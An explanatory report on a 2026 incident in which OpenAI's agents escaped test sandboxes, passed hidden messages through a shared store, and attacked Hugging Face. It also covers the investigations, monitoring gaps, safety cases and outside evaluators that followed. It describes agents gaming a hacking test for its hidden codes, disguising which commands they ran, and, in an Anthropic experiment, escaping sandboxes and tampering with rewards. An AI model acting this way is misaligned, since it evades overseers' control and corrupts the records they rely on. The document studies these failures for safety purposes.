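According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began in May. OpenAI's agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that had no internet access but could fetch software from a shared internal store. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note in the store for other agents, and on 26 May another used the store to reach the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed both kinds of behaviour late that month. On 4 July heavy use by agents crashed the store, and the managers who handled the crash did not understand how serious the earlier behaviour was. The security team rebuilt the store, and the hacking tests resumed.

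By 8 July the agents had found a new way to leave each other messages. They were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into software and bring back a hidden code as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the codes without breaking into anything. But they had read about the test online and expected the scoring program to check how they got each code. On 11 July they began a large-scale attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn more about the scoring. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how the codes were obtained, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

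Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and announced the link the next day.

### Two reports on 26 August

OpenAI published its findings and a longer technical report on 26 August. The same day, METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

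A week after OpenAI's admission, METR called for companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, according to The Decoder. Its investigators arrived at OpenAI on 29 July, so soon afterwards that the two organisations were probably already discussing the visit when METR made its call. OpenAI first invited them for two days, then asked them back twice, for six days in all. It also gave them more data after they pointed out gaps.

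METR took no fee but accepted about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It had about 1,300 extremely long records of what individual agents had done and written, and it left much of the reading to other AI agents, which it described as often unreliable. Some of the records were also unreliable, because the agents being studied had learned to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. They had done this at least once in about 7 per cent of the records that METR checked.

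OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation, which did not cover the events in training, OpenAI's response or its planned repairs. The most embarrassing facts about OpenAI's management therefore come from OpenAI itself, including those reported in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). METR admitted that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its choices in drafting the report, but it stood by its conclusions. Journal referees face less of this pressure because authors cannot choose a different referee next time.

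The two reports suggest that OpenAI's main failure was not applying safeguards it already had. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they act, and a second model can check that text for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's researchers had described this kind of monitoring in a 2025 preprint, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, and the company used it on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had improved the monitor during the investigation, when it already knew what to look for. Even so, the company could have decided to use monitoring more widely without waiting for new research.

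### Pauses and repairs

OpenAI restricted access to the model that had led the attack. It also paused reinforcement learning for models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring in every training run or test that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest released model at the time of the breach. If staff receive one of the most serious alerts and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the run or test.

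OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had got into real computer systems. An outside tester had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet, and the models had been told they had no internet access. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says it then paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier training tasks.

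Anthropic also set new conditions for outside testers. Before a test, they should have the model try to escape from the sandbox under close supervision, and confirm that every task is solvable in principle. During the test, they should watch the model in real time and stop it if it goes beyond its instructions. Anthropic wrote these conditions and put them into use within about a month, but they bind only the organisations that test its models.

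Some of Anthropic's largest changes had begun before any of these incidents became public.

| Change | Date in 2026 | What came first |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic undoes three days of a model's training | February | Staff saw signs that the model was cheating for rewards |
| Anthropic freezes changes to its training tasks for about a month | April | Faulty tasks were arriving faster than staff could check them |
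| Anthropic moves about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy | From April | Its security team judged that risks were growing faster than defences |
| OpenAI pauses training of models meant for release | By mid-August | The July breach and, separately, the abilities of its next model |
| OpenAI extends chain-of-thought monitoring | August | The July breach |
| Anthropic pauses outside hacking tests and sets new conditions | By the end of August | OpenAI's disclosure, then Anthropic's own incidents |

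Neither company attributes any of these changes to a law or a new paper. Anthropic is the only source for the February and April entries, and in August it had a reason to show that it had been careful before the scandal. Its account does include unflattering details. During the April freeze, staff found problems in more than 10 per cent of the training tasks in use, and human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.

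Older research still influenced how both companies understood the problem. They call the cheating "reward hacking", a term that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* helped establish ten years earlier. Anthropic also tries to avoid training on a model's chain of thought, because this could teach the model to hide its reasoning, as happened in an experiment reported in OpenAI's 2025 preprint. In the spring, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally trained on the chain of thought in some runs, despite knowing about the research.

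Anthropic also tested its researchers' suspicion that the incidents happened because models learn to ignore limits when faulty training tasks reward cheating. The researchers trained a model on 80 real tasks on which models had cheated or could have. In simulations based partly on the July breach, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' simulated systems and tampered with its own rewards. Neither the same model before this training nor several commercially available Claude models misbehaved to the same degree.

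That comparison is the kind of control condition that the AI Security Institute had found missing from many studies of scheming. But another model simulated the outside world, and Anthropic chose the tests and judged the results. Anthropic published the experiment on its own blog less than six weeks after OpenAI's admission, sooner than a conference could have reviewed it.

### Safety cases for training runs

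In September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to produce a safety case before they continue training the most capable models. British offshore operators have had to produce safety cases since the 1990s, and researchers had been adapting the idea to AI for more than two years.

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, published by Joshua Clymer and colleagues in March 2024, described four arguments a developer could make. The developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, or that the controls around it are strong enough to prevent one. If neither is true, the developer can argue that the model is trustworthy, or rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have themselves proved credible. In October 2024, almost two years before OpenAI's proposal, the preprint *Safety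 cases for frontier AI* argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and counted training as part of development.

Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute worked through an example with colleagues elsewhere in *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025). It concerns an agent that a company uses internally and that might try to send out secret data. Testers deliberately build a version that tries to do this. The safety case then depends on three claims:

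1. The testers got the best performance they could out of the hostile version.
2. The company's controls work at least as well in everyday use as they did in the test.
3. The company made cautious assumptions when it used the test results to estimate the risk in everyday use.

In a similar safety case for its July tests, OpenAI would have had to claim that agents could not reach the internet or one another, or that monitors would catch them if they did. The team that noticed the agents' behaviour in May already had evidence against the first claim, and the second was false because nobody had switched the monitors on. Writing the claims down might have exposed these problems. But it would have helped only if the May findings had reached the person responsible for the safety case and that person had the power to stop the tests. A company can produce a safety case and still overlook known warnings,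 as happened with the Nimrod aircraft.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) bring the older tradition into this debate. All three work at the University of York, and their definition of a safety case is almost the same as the one Tim Kelly proposed there in 2003. In March 2026 they still called the debate about frontier AI "nascent". They published the paper in the IASEAI proceedings, so at least some peer-reviewed work on the subject existed before OpenAI's statement.

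OpenAI's proposal differs from offshore practice in two ways. An offshore regulator has to accept the safety case, whereas an AI company can continue training without any regulator accepting one. An offshore platform also changes slowly, while a model gains new abilities during the training that the safety case is supposed to cover, so the developer would have to predict those abilities or keep updating the safety case.

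No company seems to have published a complete safety case for a training run by early December. In November, OpenAI described its outside assessments as complementing "our safety cases" (quoted by thezvi), so it may have written some for internal use. Apollo Research's ongoing assessment at OpenAI resembles a safety case. Apollo is examining whether models could secretly work against their developers, based on four claims: training did not encourage them to do this, demanding tests do not bring it out, models have not tried it during internal use, and their written reasoning would reveal an attempt. If Apollo publishes the evidence for each claim, readers will see much of what a safety case would contain.

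### The pledges and the White House accord

Amodei and Altman promised on 12 September to let evaluators work inside their companies, less than three weeks after the reports on the July breach. Researchers had also left Anthropic and warned publicly about the dangers of AI, as CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports. The pledges therefore followed both an incident and public pressure, but evaluators had some of this access before then. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies had shared their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

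On 29 September Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor or evaluator and a board committee for safety, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalty for breaking it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic mentions both the accord and its own earlier pledge. OpenAI mentions only the accord, according to thezvi, who suspects the company is backing away from Altman's stronger promise. Both companies had made their pledges 17 days before the accord, so it cannot have given them the idea. It may have helped OpenAI do less, because "independent assessments" are easier to provide than employee-level access.

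By December both companies had given outside evaluators access, but on different terms. Anthropic is developing three levels of access, and only METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish, according to CNA. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

OpenAI announced on 16 November that its four evaluators are Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and plans to test its monitoring. Transluce, a research organisation, will spend six weeks on site checking whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

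These projects target the weaknesses that the July breach exposed, but the evaluators have limited contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

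Conversations with staff are important because one team knew about the warning signs in May, but the managers who needed to know did not. OpenAI had dismissed three employees that autumn, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Both had co-written papers on AI safety cases before joining the company. Balesni reported that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If they are, a formal right to interview staff is worth less, whichever account of the dismissals is right.

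California sued OpenAI in the week of the company's announcement. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the July breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. The lawsuit did not prompt the scheme, because OpenAI had said weeks earlier that it was finalising contracts, and Transluce's announcement is dated 13 November. A court could still force OpenAI to do things that evaluators can only recommend.

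### Checking research that AI speeds up

METR's most detailed assessment so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published the assessment on 5 November. METR interviewed staff and had access to information about training, computing power and the test results of unreleased models.

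METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks nearly twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On Anthropic's index of test results, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was very unsure of that number. Researchers told METR that AI mostly assisted them and seldom worked alone.

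METR could correct weaker evidence because it had seen Anthropic's internal data. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR gave these answers very little weight because staff had put little effort into them and because one person working faster does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's estimate was higher because it included unreleased Anthropic models that no outside academic could have tested.

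Readers cannot check METR's work because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes an Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, who accepted that this made checking harder but said that publishing the details would hand competitors "a roadmap". If he is right, publishing them would worsen the danger METR was studying. But without them, the public has to trust METR's judgement, much as it had to trust Anthropic's before. A second evaluator with the same access could test that judgement without publishing anything secret. That evaluator could well reach a different conclusion, since METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret some of the evidence.

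McCandlish also said that this project is separate from the September pledge and began well before it. He said Anthropic started the process with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. But METR's work at the company began on 12 August, three weeks after OpenAI admitted its role in the July breach, so his account does not show whether the breach affected how much access METR got.

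Anthropic's safety policy sets one of its thresholds at a doubling in the speed of AI progress, and METR's range runs from well below that to well above it. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

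That review came out 16 weeks after the date it describes, almost as long as NeurIPS takes to decide on a paper. An evaluator inside a company can raise concerns privately before the review is published, but a conference reviewer cannot do this for a model that nobody has submitted. However, if Anthropic is developing models nearly twice as fast as before, 16 weeks now covers about as much progress as 30 weeks used to. Evaluators may have to rely more on AI systems to keep up, as METR did when investigating the July breach. They would then need a way to check those systems too.
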